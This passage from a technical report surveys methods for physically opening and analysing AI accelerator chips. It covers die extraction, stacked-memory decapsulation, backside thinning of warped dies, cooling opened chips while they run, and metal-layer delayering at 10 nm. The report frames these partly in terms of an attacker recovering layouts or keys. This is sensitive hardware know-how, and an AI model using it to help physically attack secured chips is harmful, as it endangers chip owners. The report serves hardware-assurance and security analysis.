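JIACO staff co-wrote the GlobalFoundries paper of 2020, the NVIDIA paper and the Intel paper. The NVIDIA paper also has a co-author from Allied High Tech Products, which sells milling equipment. Hunt and colleagues had no co-author from a tool company, but Bader had worked with JIACO on the earlier paper. Still, chip manufacturers have reason to avoid a method that ruins their samples, so their repeated use of this one is better evidence than the seller's description. Tibben says more than 100 JIACO machines are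 in use, so a well-funded attacker could probably get access to one without serious difficulty.

### Stacked memory

An HBM stack adds a different problem, because its dies are very thin and lie directly on top of one another. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied a simpler version of it. *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package* (Kor, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes their attempt to reach each die in a four-die stack while keeping it sound enough for further analysis. They could expose a large, thin die by combining lasers, mechanical removal and chemicals, but packages warped and dies cracked in the process. A follow-up, *Sample preparation for deprocessing of 3D multi-die stacked package* (Kor, Liu and Gan, 2020), covers removing the layers of a single die while it remains in the stack. The dies in this work were about 100 micrometres thick.

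Cracking is a likely result of taking such a stack apart. Silicon, resin and metal shrink by different amounts as a package cools after assembly, which leaves each layer pulling on its neighbours. Removing a layer upsets the balance and the rest bends. A plate's resistance to bending is

D = Et³ / 12(1 − ν²)

where t is its thickness, E is the stiffness of the material and ν, Poisson's ratio, describes how far it narrows when stretched. Thickness matters most because D depends on its cube. A die of 100 micrometres has less than a four-hundredth of the bending stiffness of a standard wafer three quarters of a millimetre thick.

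HBM dies are thinner still. A standard HBM3 stack is about 720 micrometres high, so twelve memory dies and a controller average only 55 micrometres each, including the joints between them. A 55-micrometre die has about a sixth of the bending stiffness of the Nanyang dies. Adding dies without making the stack much taller makes each one even thinner and puts more joints between the top of the stack and the controller at the bottom.

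How much this matters depends on which dies the analyst needs. If each die has a 95 per cent chance of surviving intact, the chance of recovering all of them is about 81 per cent for a stack of four and 54 per cent for a stack of twelve. But the memory dies in a stack normally share a design, so someone studying the circuit may need only one good memory die and the controller. The others can be ground away, which is much easier than lifting them off intact. TechInsights cut and delayered the twelve-die Micron stack, showing that commercial laboratories can already study stacks of this height, from the interposer joints up through the memory, when the stack doesn't have to survive.

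Manufacturers trying to explain a failure have less freedom, because the fault could be in any of the dies. ASM International recorded that failure analysts at a 2021 meeting expected that traditional methods might not reach both the top and bottom dies of a stack. Four years later, a similar group discussed ways to locate faults in HBM without any sample preparation, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 System in Package (SIP) User Group* (2026). Stress also remained a concern, and Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (2026) mentions a remedy in which the analyst deliberately lets layers separate slightly so that the area of interest can relax.

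### Hybrid bonding

In hybrid bonding, manufacturers polish two surfaces almost perfectly flat, press them together and heat them until the copper pads join, according to Kottur and colleagues at the University of Florida (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026). The insulation around the pads also bonds. An analyst trying to get between the dies has no solder to melt and no underfill to remove with oxygen plasma, so the two dies behave mechanically almost like one piece.

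Inspection is also harder. Gaps and poor contacts lie beneath other layers and may be extremely small. Kottur and colleagues find that common non-destructive methods often lack the resolution to detect them.

The Micron stack contains underfill, so it does not depend on hybrid bonds alone. In AMD's MI300 series, which uses hybrid bonds, an analyst who wants to reach a lower die will generally have to grind away the compute dies above it, destroying their circuits, or go in from below through the interposer. Recovering the designs of both the compute dies and the lower die would probably take at least two packages.

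Hybrid bonds still allow some kinds of access. In the same issue of Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Jacobs, of the Belgian research institute imec, describes test chips made by bonding two wafers. The imec team removed the top wafer's silicon above a chain of bonds, scanned the chain with a laser while measuring its electrical behaviour, and located individual faulty connections. A cross-section then confirmed the fault. Such test chains have no working processor above them. On a product, the same opening would destroy any transistors in its path but could still expose the bonds for inspection.

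### Separating a processor die from its interposer

The processor die can stay in place for many purposes, and must stay in place for an attack on a running chip. *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (2019), a tutorial for failure analysts, lists many metal layers and flip-chip packaging as reasons to work from the back of the die.

The die can also stay in its package during destructive delayering from the back, with the package serving as a holder. However, the package may be warped, and it is large. Hunt and colleagues needed a special microscope chamber for their module, and the MI300X package is nearly 77 mm long.

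The analyst has to separate the die from the package to start from the thick upper wiring, inspect the pads on the die's face or use an instrument that accepts only small samples. Separation may also help if stress in the package makes the die impossible to work on evenly, although freeing the die changes its shape too.

Most of the underfill beneath a large die is hard to reach from the edges. The centre of a die 26 mm wide is 13 mm from the nearest edge, and the gap beneath the die is only tens of micrometres high, so plasma would have to travel hundreds of times the gap's height to reach the middle. In the P100, plasma could not clear enough underfill to expose the microbumps. Heat melts solder but doesn't dissolve hardened resin, and the strong chemicals that do can damage the wiring. It is often more practical to grind away the substrate and interposer from below, which destroys everything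 under the die but avoids pulling on the die itself.

Die extraction is nevertheless a commercial service. EAG's *Package to Die* describes extracting dies from a wide range of packages and reports growing demand due to multi-chip modules and 3D packaging. Notes published by ASM International describe a lower-cost method from Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, for extracting and delayering an encapsulated flip chip. The method works well near the edges of the die, which seriously limits its use if the circuit of interest is in the middle of a reticle-sized processor.

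### How far to trust the success stories

Almost none of these reports gives a preparation yield, and their authors, like teardown companies, tend to publish the cases that worked. Tan (2025) promises "various successful case studies" in the abstract of *Enhanced sample preparation of advanced semiconductor device package with microwave induced plasma*, a Nanyang thesis associated with AMD's Singapore subsidiary. Finding the right conditions for each case may well have taken failed attempts.

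A single success is weak evidence even if nobody has hidden a failure. If a laboratory succeeds in all of n independent attempts, the lowest success rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/n). This is 5 per cent for one attempt and 74 per cent for ten. It would take 59 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 95 per cent. No laboratory is likely to open 59 current accelerators for this purpose, given what they cost, though a manufacturer with a supply of rejected parts could come closest.

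Success also means different things in different reports. Biswas and colleagues relied on images, Analog Devices on curve traces, and Hunt and colleagues on finding a known fault in passive wiring. None of these tests would show that an accelerator could still run a demanding program, or that a stored key had survived. Images can also mislead by making existing damage look like the result of the analysts' work. *Backside Analysis–Driven Root Cause Confirmation of Sample FA Cases* (2026) covers several cracked stacks that analysts had to examine systematically from the back to rule out their own work as the cause.

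Some of the bias may make the job look harder than it is. Failure analysts often receive parts that are already cracked, overheated or badly bonded, and they have to preserve a defect even though they might not know exactly where it is. An attacker can start with undamaged chips and practise on several. Someone who only wants the layout can accept corroded microbumps and a broken interposer, as long as the processor die stays intact.

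## Measurements of thinning large, warped dies from the back

After a laboratory exposes the back of a processor die, up to three quarters of a millimetre of blank silicon still covers the transistors. Grinding and polishing this silicon is harder than thinning a flat wafer, which is routine, because a packaged die is curved and changes shape as it is thinned.

### Why a packaged die is curved

Uneven shrinkage during cooling bends a processor die, just as it strains stacked memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mitigating Warpage In Multi-Chiplet Systems* gives expansion coefficients of 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius for silicon, 16.7 for copper and 11 to 17 for a common circuit-board laminate. The manufacturer joins the die to the substrate while both are hot, and the solder and underfill lock them together. If the package cools by 120 °C, a 33 mm length of silicon shrinks by about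 10 micrometres, while the same length of laminate, at 14 parts per million per degree, shrinks by about 55. The laminate can't slide past the silicon, so the package bends, usually leaving the centre of the die higher than its corners.

ULTRA TEC's *A straightforward guide to the preparation of curved and warped ic's* compares this warping to that of a bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that curl as the temperature changes. The company, which sells preparation equipment, says the centre and edge of larger dies differ in height by 200 micrometres or more.

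A silicon interposer shrinks at the same rate as the dies on top of it, so most of the mismatch is at the joint between interposer and substrate, but the package still bends. Two 2.5D test packages bowed by 198 and 250 micrometres at room temperature, and both curved the other way at 250 °C. The flatter one had four HBM stacks, while the other had two stacks and two blank pieces of silicon. These measurements are of whole packages, not single dies, but they suggest that an analyst should practise on the same product rather than another of similar size.

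The most detailed public account of the problem is a three-part series by Kirk Martin, founder of RKD Systems, which makes thinning machines. The first part, *Processes for Thinning and Polishing Highly Warped Die* (Martin, 2022), explains that heating the package to any one temperature would not flatten the die, because the die and the substrate would each be nearly flat at a different temperature and the manufacturer joined them at a third. Uneven amounts of copper in the wiring add smaller bumps.

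### Why the curve changes

Stephen Timoshenko's 1925 analysis of bimetallic thermostats, which Martin cites, gives the curvature of two bonded layers as

κ = 6 Δα ΔT (1 + m)² / { h [3(1 + m)² + (1 + mn)(m² + 1/mn)] }

where Δα is the difference between their expansion coefficients, ΔT is the change in temperature, h is their combined thickness, m is the thickness of the silicon divided by that of the substrate, and n is the same ratio for stiffness. Across a width L, the bow is κL²/8.

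The formula leaves out the underfill and the interposer, but it shows how the bow depends on the silicon's thickness. For a die 26 mm wide on a substrate 1.5 mm thick and about a fifth as stiff as silicon, cooled by 120 °C, it gives a bow of about 76 µm when the silicon is 770 µm thick. The bow rises to about 87 µm when the silicon is thinned to 300 µm, then falls to 48 µm at a thickness of 50 µm and 14 µm at a thickness of 10 µm. It rises at first because thinner silicon resists bending less, and falls later because the silicon becomes too weak to bend the substrate.

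Imec research reported by Semiconductor Engineering found that whole wafers bow more as the silicon gets thinner. In the second part of his series, Martin (2023) describes packaged dies that flatten when released from their holder after thinning. These descriptions seem to conflict, but a structural difference helps to reconcile them, since a wafer carries only a thin film of wiring, whereas a packaged die sits on a thick substrate.

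A flatter die is still under stress. The package pushes on the silicon about as hard as before, but there is less silicon to bear the load, and at some thickness the die breaks. The wax that holds the package in the machine carries part of the force, so the die is most likely to break when the operator removes the sample.

The wax also creeps. Martin reports that grinding a 16 by 20 mm die from 770 to 155 micrometres takes about an hour, during which the centre can rise by up to 15 micrometres. The tool removes whatever has risen, leaving the centre thinner by the same amount. A surface map made at the start is therefore out of date before the grinding ends, and the movement continues for many hours afterwards.

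X-ray images give some independent support for the effect of thickness. Diamond Light Source's *warped microchips* shows a package with four stacked dies, where the three 50-micrometre dies are visibly wavy and the 300-micrometre die is nearly flat. However, glue holds the thick die to a metal frame, so thickness may not be the only reason it is flatter.

### Grinding flat and following the curve

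Suppose a die bows upward so that the transistors at its centre sit 60 micrometres higher than those at its corners. If an analyst grinds the back flat and stops with 5 micrometres of silicon over the central transistors, about 65 micrometres will remain over those at the corners. Thinning the corners to 5 micrometres as well would take the tool 55 micrometres past the central transistors, through all the wiring and into the solder.

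If a 26 by 33 mm die bows in a smooth parabola, only about 13 per cent of its area has less than 10 micrometres of silicon left when the analyst stops thinning. That may be enough to examine one block near the middle, but it is not enough to photograph the whole transistor layer.

One early remedy was to keep the flat grinding plate and reduce the warp. Tsao and Valliant's patent from the early 2000s, *Method for global die thinning and polishing of flip-chip packaged integrated circuits*, describes measuring the silicon at five or more points, adjusting the machine and grinding again. Once the die is thin, the operator warms it and lets it cool to relieve some of the stress before the next round.

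Newer machines move the tool up and down to follow the die's curve. Chivas and Silverman (2014), in *Adaptive grinding and polishing of packaged integrated circuits*, built thickness and flatness measurements into a five-axis milling machine so that it could keep the silicon at a uniform thickness as the die changed shape. Following the curve also shortened polishing time. *Backside Sample Preparation Challenges for Fault Localization Analysis of Flip Chip Package* (2013) compared flat and curved thinning on flip chips and favoured the curved method for its uniformity across large dies.

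The machine has to know the thickness of the silicon as well as the height of its surface. Near-infrared light reflects partly from the polished back and partly from the circuit side, and the two reflections strengthen or cancel each other depending on the wavelength. If two neighbouring peaks in brightness occur at wavelengths λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₁ the longer, the thickness is roughly

t = λ₁λ₂ / 2n(λ₁ − λ₂)

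where n, the refractive index of silicon, is about 3.5. Near 1,300 nanometres the peaks are about 5 nanometres apart for 50 micrometres of silicon and about 50 nanometres apart for 5 micrometres.

The method fails on a rough surface, so the operator has to smooth the die after coarse grinding before the readings are reliable. Coarse grinding also leaves cracks, which Martin estimates are 50 to 100 micrometres deep, and the operator has to remove all of the damaged silicon with finer abrasives. Areas packed with transistors reflect very little light, so the operator may have to move a measuring point to get a reading.

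When the silicon is only a few micrometres thick, very small disturbances matter. The third part of the series, Martin (2024), calculates that a 20 mm length of steel tool shaft grows by 1.7 micrometres if a heating vent warms it by 5 °C. That is more than the thickness of the silicon when the target is 1 micrometre. A flake of dead skin can be 7 micrometres thick and can tilt the die if it gets under the sample holder.

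An electron microscope can also check the thickness once the silicon is this thin. Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance*, imaged a programmable chip at six beam energies. Electrons with more energy penetrate further, from about 1 micrometre at the lowest setting to about 4 at the highest, so the energy at which circuits become visible indicates how much silicon covers them. The method gave a thickness of about 2 micrometres, while a commercial instrument measured an average of 2.2. This result comes from one quarter of one image, so it is promising but preliminary. The team wants to use thickness maps made this way to guide an ion beam that would even out the remaining silicon before delayering.

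### Published results

Chivas, DiBattista and Silverman (2015), in *Adaptive Grinding and Polishing of Silicon Integrated Circuits to Ultra-Thin Remaining Thickness*, report the best tolerance over a whole die. They left 3 ± 0.8 micrometres of silicon across an 11 mm square die in a test package. They also thinned an active device of 8.0 by 13.7 mm to 5 micrometres. They wanted to let analysts use visible light, which gives sharper images than infrared but cannot penetrate thick silicon. Chivas and Silverman worked for Varioscale, which makes thinning machines.

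A later result from outside the company showed less even thinning. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues mapped a thinned Intel processor and found that the remaining silicon ranged from 3 to 6.5 micrometres thick. This 3.5-micrometre spread is more than twice the 1.6 micrometres implied by the 2015 tolerance. The result is from one processor, but the team published it to illustrate uneven thinning, so it had no reason to choose its best sample.

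Martin recommends a less ambitious target for the whole die, 50 ± 2.5 micrometres of remaining silicon. An operator can reach this on an 18 mm square flip chip in five to six hours, from mounting to final polish. These figures exclude the edges. Tools cannot travel far enough past the die to thin them properly, partly because capacitors and other components get in the way.

At 50 micrometres the sample should survive handling, and most chips can be powered. The analyst uses infrared instruments to find the area of interest and then thins only that area to less than 10 micrometres. Martin estimates that the two stages take hours, while thinning a whole die to below 10 micrometres takes days. In the second part, Martin advises against areas larger than 4 mm square, because the die's curvature starts to affect the result. The hole has to be wider than the area of interest to give the tool room.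 In one worked example in the third part, it is 8.2 mm across.

Martin expects a variation of less than ±1.5 micrometres when the local target is 5 micrometres. A target of 1 micrometre is much harder because an ordinary machine can position its tool only to within about a micrometre. The 2023 article describes the 1-micrometre target as achievable, "but not every time with every sample", and calls that inconsistency unacceptable for a chip that cannot be replaced.

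These figures are an experienced practitioner's statement of what careful work achieves, and the series doesn't report how many dies they are based on. Martin concludes in the third part, which ASM International published in 2024, that a moderately skilled operator can thin "every live sample" to the desired thickness after a few practice runs. This is more optimistic than the warning about 1 micrometre. The claim depends on the practice runs, as Martin treats failure-analysis samples as one of a kind and wants the whole process settled on other chips first.

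A comparison at Sacramento State is smaller but gives a sample count. It tested three cutting schedules on five flip chips each, varying how deeply the tool could cut at each stage. The target was 15 micrometres, and the intermediate schedule did best, with an average of 16 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.62. If that deviation describes the differences between the five chips, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.8, so the experiment is weak evidence of which schedule is best. It is stronger evidence that an ordinary five-axis mill can get within a micrometre or two of the target.

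Only Tsao and Valliant's patent states a yield, which is 80 per cent or more for dies thinned to about 10 micrometres. It gives this figure as typical of the method, without a count of dies or a definition of a good one, and a patent's description doesn't have to meet the standards of an experiment. Its machines are also more than twenty years old. The figure is still useful because it allows for a loss of up to one die in five, while the later articles mostly describe successes. Even if all fifteen Sacramento State chips survived, that would show only that the success rate was at least about 82 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

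| Result | Area (mm²) | Silicon left (µm) | Time | Samples or yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivas and colleagues, test package | 121 | 3 ± 0.8 | – | – |
| Chivas and colleagues, active device | 109 | 5 | – | – |
| Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, Intel processor | – | 3 to 6.5 | – | 1 sample |
| Martin, whole die | 324 | 50 ± 2.5, except edges | 5 to 6 hours | – |
| Martin, local area | up to about 16 | 5 ± 1.5 | – | – |
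| Sacramento State, best schedule | – | 16 on average (target 15) | – | 5 samples |
| Tsao and Valliant | – | about 10 | – | at least 80% yield |

*Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* lists other ways to remove silicon, including plasma etching over a whole die and ion beams or laser-driven chemistry in a small area. In *IC Backside De-processing Physical Failure Analysis with Laser Ablation Technique*, Yu, Quah and colleagues combined a laser with chemical etching and reported shorter preparation and easier handling than with conventional methods. They worked on memory chips for cars and aimed to expose defects, not to keep the chips running.

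Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, described a process for removing 640 micrometres of silicon with thickness variations below 1 micrometre. The layer underneath could lose no more than 5 nanometres. Sandia reported that these requirements strained the capabilities of its tools.

### From 324 to 800 square millimetres

The largest die in these results has about two fifths of the area of an accelerator die, and the 3-micrometre result covers about a seventh of that area. There appears to be no public measurement of silicon thickness across a thinned die near 800 square millimetres. The closest is an advertisement by the equipment maker Allied High Tech (2024) for thinning a "large" die to 5 micrometres, which gives no area, tolerance or number of samples.

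Manufacturers have almost certainly thinned large dies better than published results show. *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a set of slides by Chambers, an NVIDIA vice-president, includes an image of an advanced GPU taken through its back with a high-resolution lens. Chambers also credits infrared access through the silicon with more than twenty years of useful fault-finding. NVIDIA must therefore be able to thin at least some GPUs well enough for these methods, but the slides don't give the die's size, the silicon thickness or the number of failures.

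Extrapolating from the smaller dies requires several assumptions, the simplest being that the curvature stays the same. Bow then increases with the square of the distance from the centre. The corner of an 18 mm square die is 12.7 mm from its centre, and that of a 26 by 33 mm die is 21 mm away, so a bow of 22 micrometres on the smaller die would become 60 micrometres on the larger one. A machine that follows the surface can handle a taller curve, but the slopes near the edges would also be steeper, and a flat tool removes silicon more slowly from a sloping surface because it touches less of it.

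Accelerators with two processor dies are harder to level, because the middle of the package may lie between the dies. On a package with the same curvature, a 26 mm wide die that starts at the middle would be about 90 micrometres lower at its outer edge than at its inner edge. Tilting the package to level one die tilts the other further.

Larger dies also need more measurement points. Nine points on an 18 mm square die give one reading per 36 mm². The same density on an 800 mm² die takes about 22 points. With only nine, the machine could easily miss a local bump in the wiring or the substrate.

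If the total time scaled with die area, Martin's five to six hours would become about 12 to 15 for one accelerator die. Mounting and setup should take little longer on a large die, so the actual time could be lower, unless the extra warpage forces the operator to repeat steps. Yield is harder to extrapolate. If breakage came from flaws scattered evenly through the silicon, a 95 per cent chance of survival for a die of 324 square millimetres would fall to about 88 per cent for one of 800. But stress near the corners or mounting mistakes could matter much more than scattered flaws, in which case area alone would predict yield poorly.

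A tool that needs to travel past the edge of the processor die may run into an HBM stack only a fraction of a millimetre away. The tool can grind into the stack if the analyst doesn't need the memory, but a working chip may depend on it. In a 2023 article published by ASM International, Chuan Zhang of NVIDIA notes that complex packages make it difficult to prepare one die without damaging the other components, and that new probing methods require ever thinner silicon or none at all.

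Local thinning avoids much of this extrapolation. An 8.2 mm hole covers about 67 square millimetres, or 8 per cent of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die, and the silicon around it can stay 50 micrometres thick. Only someone who wants access to the whole transistor layer at once has to thin the entire die evenly to a few micrometres.

### Cooling an opened chip that has to run

An attacker or failure analyst who needs the chip running has to cool it while its back is exposed. According to Semiconductor Engineering, more than 90 per cent of a packaged chip's heat leaves through the top, which is where the analyst needs to look. A bare 800-square-millimetre die in still air sheds about half a watt when it is 60 °C hotter than the room. Feller (2026), in *The Cooling Problem That Could Bottleneck AI*, gives 700 watts for NVIDIA's H100, 1,200 for the GB200 and a projected 3,600 for Rubin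 Ultra, due in the second half of 2027.

Some accelerators never had a lid, so losing it is not the main difficulty. Thinned silicon also does little to impede heat flowing up through it. The H100 averages about 86 watts per square centimetre if all its power is attributed to the processor die. At that rate, the temperature difference across the full thickness of the silicon is only 5 or 6 °C, and thinning removes most of it.

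The trouble is that thin silicon spreads heat sideways poorly. Processors have hot spots where busy circuits crowd together, and the surrounding silicon normally carries some of that heat away to cooler areas. It does so over a distance of roughly

L = √(kt/h)

where k is the conductivity of silicon, t is its thickness and h is the heat the cooler removes per unit of area for each degree. With strong liquid cooling, L is about 2 mm for silicon 770 micrometres thick, 0.5 mm at 50 micrometres and less than 0.2 mm at 5. A hot spot a millimetre wide then has to lose nearly all its heat straight upward. Martin warns that thinning a whole die to between 1 and 10 micrometres can make it impossible to power the chip for this reason.

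Engineers have worked on the problem since well before modern accelerators. *Transparent Heat Spreader for Backside Optical Analysis of High Power GHz-Scale Microprocessors* describes a window made of diamond, which conducts heat very well and lets infrared light through. The window kept the chip's temperature stable and evened out temperature differences across the die. A later patent by Cader, Stoddard and colleagues, *Spray cooling and transparent cooling plate thermal management system*, describes cooling the edges of such a window with a spray of liquid. The patent's temperature curves are for a power density of 20 watts per square centimetre, less than a quarter of the H100's average.

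A flat window also leaves a gap over a curved die, usually filled with oil, which conducts heat poorly. At 86 watts per square centimetre, an oil film 5 micrometres thick adds nearly 30 °C. A film of 60 micrometres, the height of the bow in the earlier example, would add more than 300 °C, and the chip would fail long before it got that hot. Pressing harder closes some of the gap but puts more stress on silicon that is already stressed.

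Water can follow any shape. *Cooling mechanism for high performance device analysis* (Nonaka, Terada and colleagues, 2020) describes a contained water-cooling system that removed 200 watts while the analyst imaged the chip, including with a solid immersion lens, which sits against the silicon to sharpen the image. The team developed it partly because a diamond window that misses a hot spot can lead to thermal runaway, in which a hotter chip draws more current and heats up further. They work for Hamamatsu Photonics, which sells imaging equipment for failure analysis.

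That 200 watts is less than a third of the H100's maximum and about a sixth of the GB200's. Production cooling has advanced further. In *Advanced System Integration for High Performance Computing with Liquid Cooling* (2021), Yee, Li and colleagues cooled a high-power CoWoS package with liquid, and SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC and Microsoft have since put coolant directly into the silicon. These designs show that bare silicon can shed a great deal of heat, but they don't have to leave room for a lens or keep a clear view of the transistors, so an analyst may not be able to image the transistors while cooling the chip this way.

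Failure analysts often have to run a chip at full speed because the fault disappears otherwise, but an attacker may not need full power. A cryptographic operation might use only a small part of the die, and an attacker who controls the software could leave the rest idle, slow the clock or repeat the operation in short bursts. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) reports that engineers discussed similar compromises, including pulsed probing and local thinning, to get around the thermal limits of visible light.

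Putting power wiring on the back of the die will make this harder. Chambers says the metal blocks optical access to the transistors and suggests electron beams as a partial replacement. To use them, analysts would have to open small holes through the metal without cutting any connection the chip needs. They would also have to run and cool the chip in a vacuum, where neither air nor open water can carry heat away. NVIDIA's slides list sample preparation and cooling in a vacuum among the areas that still need significant development.

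## Experiments on removing metal layers at 10 nm and below

Thinning brings an analyst to within a few micrometres of the transistors. To recover the circuit, the analyst must then go through the wiring, which is made of copper, tungsten and insulators that wear away at different speeds under almost any abrasive, chemical or beam. If copper erodes 20 per cent faster than the surrounding insulator, an area that is half copper will lose about 90 nanometres more than a neighbouring area of solid insulator that loses 1 micrometre. The lowest wiring layers are only tens of nanometres thick, so this difference is enough to cut through two or three of them.

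The surface can also slope across the die. Staying inside a 30-nanometre layer across 26 mm allows a tilt of only about one millionth of a radian. A polishing machine has to keep the die parallel to a flat plate within this limit, even though a packaged die may bow by tens of micrometres, a thousand times the thickness of the layer. Gases and ion beams remove material from whatever surface they reach, so the die doesn't need to be level, but they must remove the same depth everywhere. After 3 micrometres of wiring has been removed, a 1 per cent difference in depth between the centre and a corner is 30 nanometres, the whole thickness of a lower layer.

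### Polishing, etching and ion beams

A cross-section of a spare sample shows the number of layers, their materials and their thicknesses. The materials and thicknesses guide the choice of method, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering.

Polishing can work on a whole die at once, but it removes more material at the leading edge. Douglass and Godin (2023), in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*, explain that this "dishing" leaves only a small usable area. The operator also has no reliable way to stop at a chosen layer and must repeatedly inspect and repolish the die. Douglass and Godin work for Denton Vacuum, which makes equipment for a competing method, but users of polishing describe similar problems. *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025) reports that polishing rounds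 the corners of a die and can damage circuits near the edge. The engineers instead stop polishing early, at a thick upper layer, and finish with an ion beam. On twelve-layer wiring stacks, they got controlled, repeatable results within 20 micrometres of the edge. This is important for accelerators because their memory interfaces are at the edges of the die.

Chemical etching also reaches the whole die. However, each layer needs different chemicals, and Douglass and Godin add that the analyst has to polish lightly between steps to get clean images. Copper is hard to remove one layer at a time because the wires and vias are connected, so a liquid that dissolves one wire can continue down a via and dissolve the wire below it.

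Plasma etching removes insulator well and gives the operator close control, but copper doesn't readily turn into a gas, so the wires stay behind and can contaminate the chamber. Laboratories therefore combine methods. Electronic Device Failure Analysis reports that the panel at a 2025 session attended by more than 80 failure analysts recommended dry etching together with mechanical polishing to keep samples flat. The panel also warned that laser delayering gives inconsistent results and can damage the sample. The participants argued at length about how to keep thin layers level, and stressed frequent inspection and protecting the surface with sacrificial material.

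An ion beam knocks atoms off the surface, a process called sputtering, and can remove metal and insulator together. A focused ion beam does this at a small spot that the machine scans over the sample. This gives the operator excellent control but is too slow for a whole chip, according to Douglass and Godin. Plasma focused ion beams, which usually fire xenon ions, deliver more current and can scan a field about 2 mm wide.

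A broad ion beam covers the entire die. Douglass and Godin give a beam width of 5 to 20 cm, measured where the intensity has fallen to 90 per cent of its maximum, and a typical chip size of 5 by 5 mm. If the intensity falls off as a parabola, the corners of a 5 mm chip under the narrowest beam lose about 6 nanometres less than the centre after 3 micrometres of removal. The corners of a 26 by 33 mm accelerator die under the same beam lose about 210 nanometres less, which is the thickness of several lower layers. The widest beam reduces this difference to about 13 nanometres. A broad beam can therefore delayer a whole accelerator die in principle, but success on small chips is weak evidence that a particular machine can do it.

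Some machines fall between these extremes and scan a beam over several millimetres. The toolmaker Fischione advertises one that mills an area of up to 10 by 10 mm, which would be an eighth of an accelerator die, and uses several detectors to adjust itself as it works. Fischione also says the machine mills to nanometre flatness, but that figure is the company's own.

| Method | Area | Control of depth | Main weakness |
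|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Whole die, with less of it usable | Repeated inspection | Dishing and rounded edges |
| Chemical etching | Whole die | Depends on the material | Different chemicals for each layer |
| Plasma etching | Whole die | Good for insulator | Leaves copper behind |
| Focused ion beam | Up to about 2 mm wide | Layer by layer | Slow |
| Scanned ion beam (Fischione) | Up to 10 by 10 mm | Automatic feedback | Few independent results |
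| Broad ion beam | Whole die | One signal for the whole die | Uneven removal on large dies |

### Finding the right layer

A perfectly level surface is useless if the analyst stops at the wrong depth. Most endpoint methods rely on the fact that a layer of wires contains much more metal than the via layer beneath it, so signals from the metal rise and fall as the beam mills through the stack.

Broad-beam machines can use a mass spectrometer, which identifies the atoms that leave the surface. The copper signal rises at each wire layer and the tantalum signal at each set of vias. In an example published by ASM International, a chip has seven copper layers, and the operator can reach the fifth from the bottom by programming the machine to stop at the third rise in the copper signal. With focused beams, Sharang, Anzalone and Vincenc Obona counted peaks in the number of electrons leaving the surface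 in *Xe Plasma vs Gallium FIB Delayering* (2019), and Kirby and Gu show a similar trace of the electric current through the sample holder in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* (2024).

All these signals are averages over the area under the beam. If the surface varies in height by the depth of a full wire-and-via pair, one part of the die enters a wire layer as another leaves it, and the peaks flatten out. A sharp peak from a small window is therefore good evidence that the window is level, but a signal collected from a whole die doesn't show which corner is too deep. With a scanned beam, the beam's position is known when each signal arrives, so the machine could in principle spend less time on the areas that are already low.

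### Delayering a whole 10 nm chip from the back

*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of whole-chip delayering at this scale. Most of the team worked for Varioscale, which makes the thinning machines behind the 3-micrometre result on an 11 mm die. Much of the research came from Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN), a project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. According to the article, RAVEN focused on the full analysis of 10 nm chips, using a new scanning argon-ion tool, a multi-beam ZEISS electron microscope, and custom software to capture and stitch the images.

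The basic idea dates back to at least 2017, when several of the same engineers worked with Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues on *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*. That paper proposed automated thinning from the back, followed by ion-beam delayering and a mosaic of SEM images. By October 2024, *Large Area Circuit Delayering from the Backside*, a conference summary, described the water-assisted argon process as a method for full chips.

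DiBattista and colleagues give three reasons for working from the back. First, the analyst sees the transistors early. Second, the analyst can examine the wells, the regions of silicon doped with impurities to make one type of transistor or the other. In an SEM, these regions look brighter or darker depending on their electrical charge, an effect called voltage contrast. A map of the wells helps the analyst tell the two types of transistor apart and identify which wires deeper in the chip carry power and which are ground. Third, the wiring layers next to the transistors are very thin and uniform, so they are quicker and easier to mill.

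Working from the back probably also helps because it exposes the finest layers first. An analyst who starts at the front has to remove several micrometres of thick wiring before reaching them, and unevenness builds up on the way. From the back, the beam has removed only tens of nanometres when it reaches the finest layers, so a 1 per cent error is less than a nanometre. Errors still accumulate, but by the time they are large, the analyst has reached layers hundreds of nanometres thick.

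This works only if the starting surface is level with the transistors, and mechanical thinning alone can't make it so. The team thinned the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, then removed the rest with a reactive gas that stops at the shallow trench isolation, the oxide between neighbouring transistors. Thin areas reach the oxide first and wait for the thick ones. The oxide lost in the meantime is

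loss = Δ / S

where Δ is the variation in silicon thickness and S is the number of times faster the gas removes silicon than oxide. For the 3.5-micrometre spread that Dizon-Paradis and colleagues measured on a thinned Intel processor, S has to be at least 700 to keep the loss below 5 nanometres. With a selective enough gas, an uneven layer of silicon leaves an almost even layer of oxide.

The gas removed everything made of silicon, including the transistors. These were FinFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins of silicon. The isolation oxide survived, so the gaps in it can still show where the transistors were. Information about the silicon itself, including the wells, has to come from images taken before this step.

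The team then switched to a beam of argon ions about 200 micrometres wide. Argon alone would remove some materials faster than others, so they added water vapour, which sticks to the surface and slows the removal of each material by a different amount until the rates are nearly equal. An uneven supply of water would cause uneven erosion, so they replaced the usual narrow gas nozzle with a wide outlet to supply the whole die evenly.

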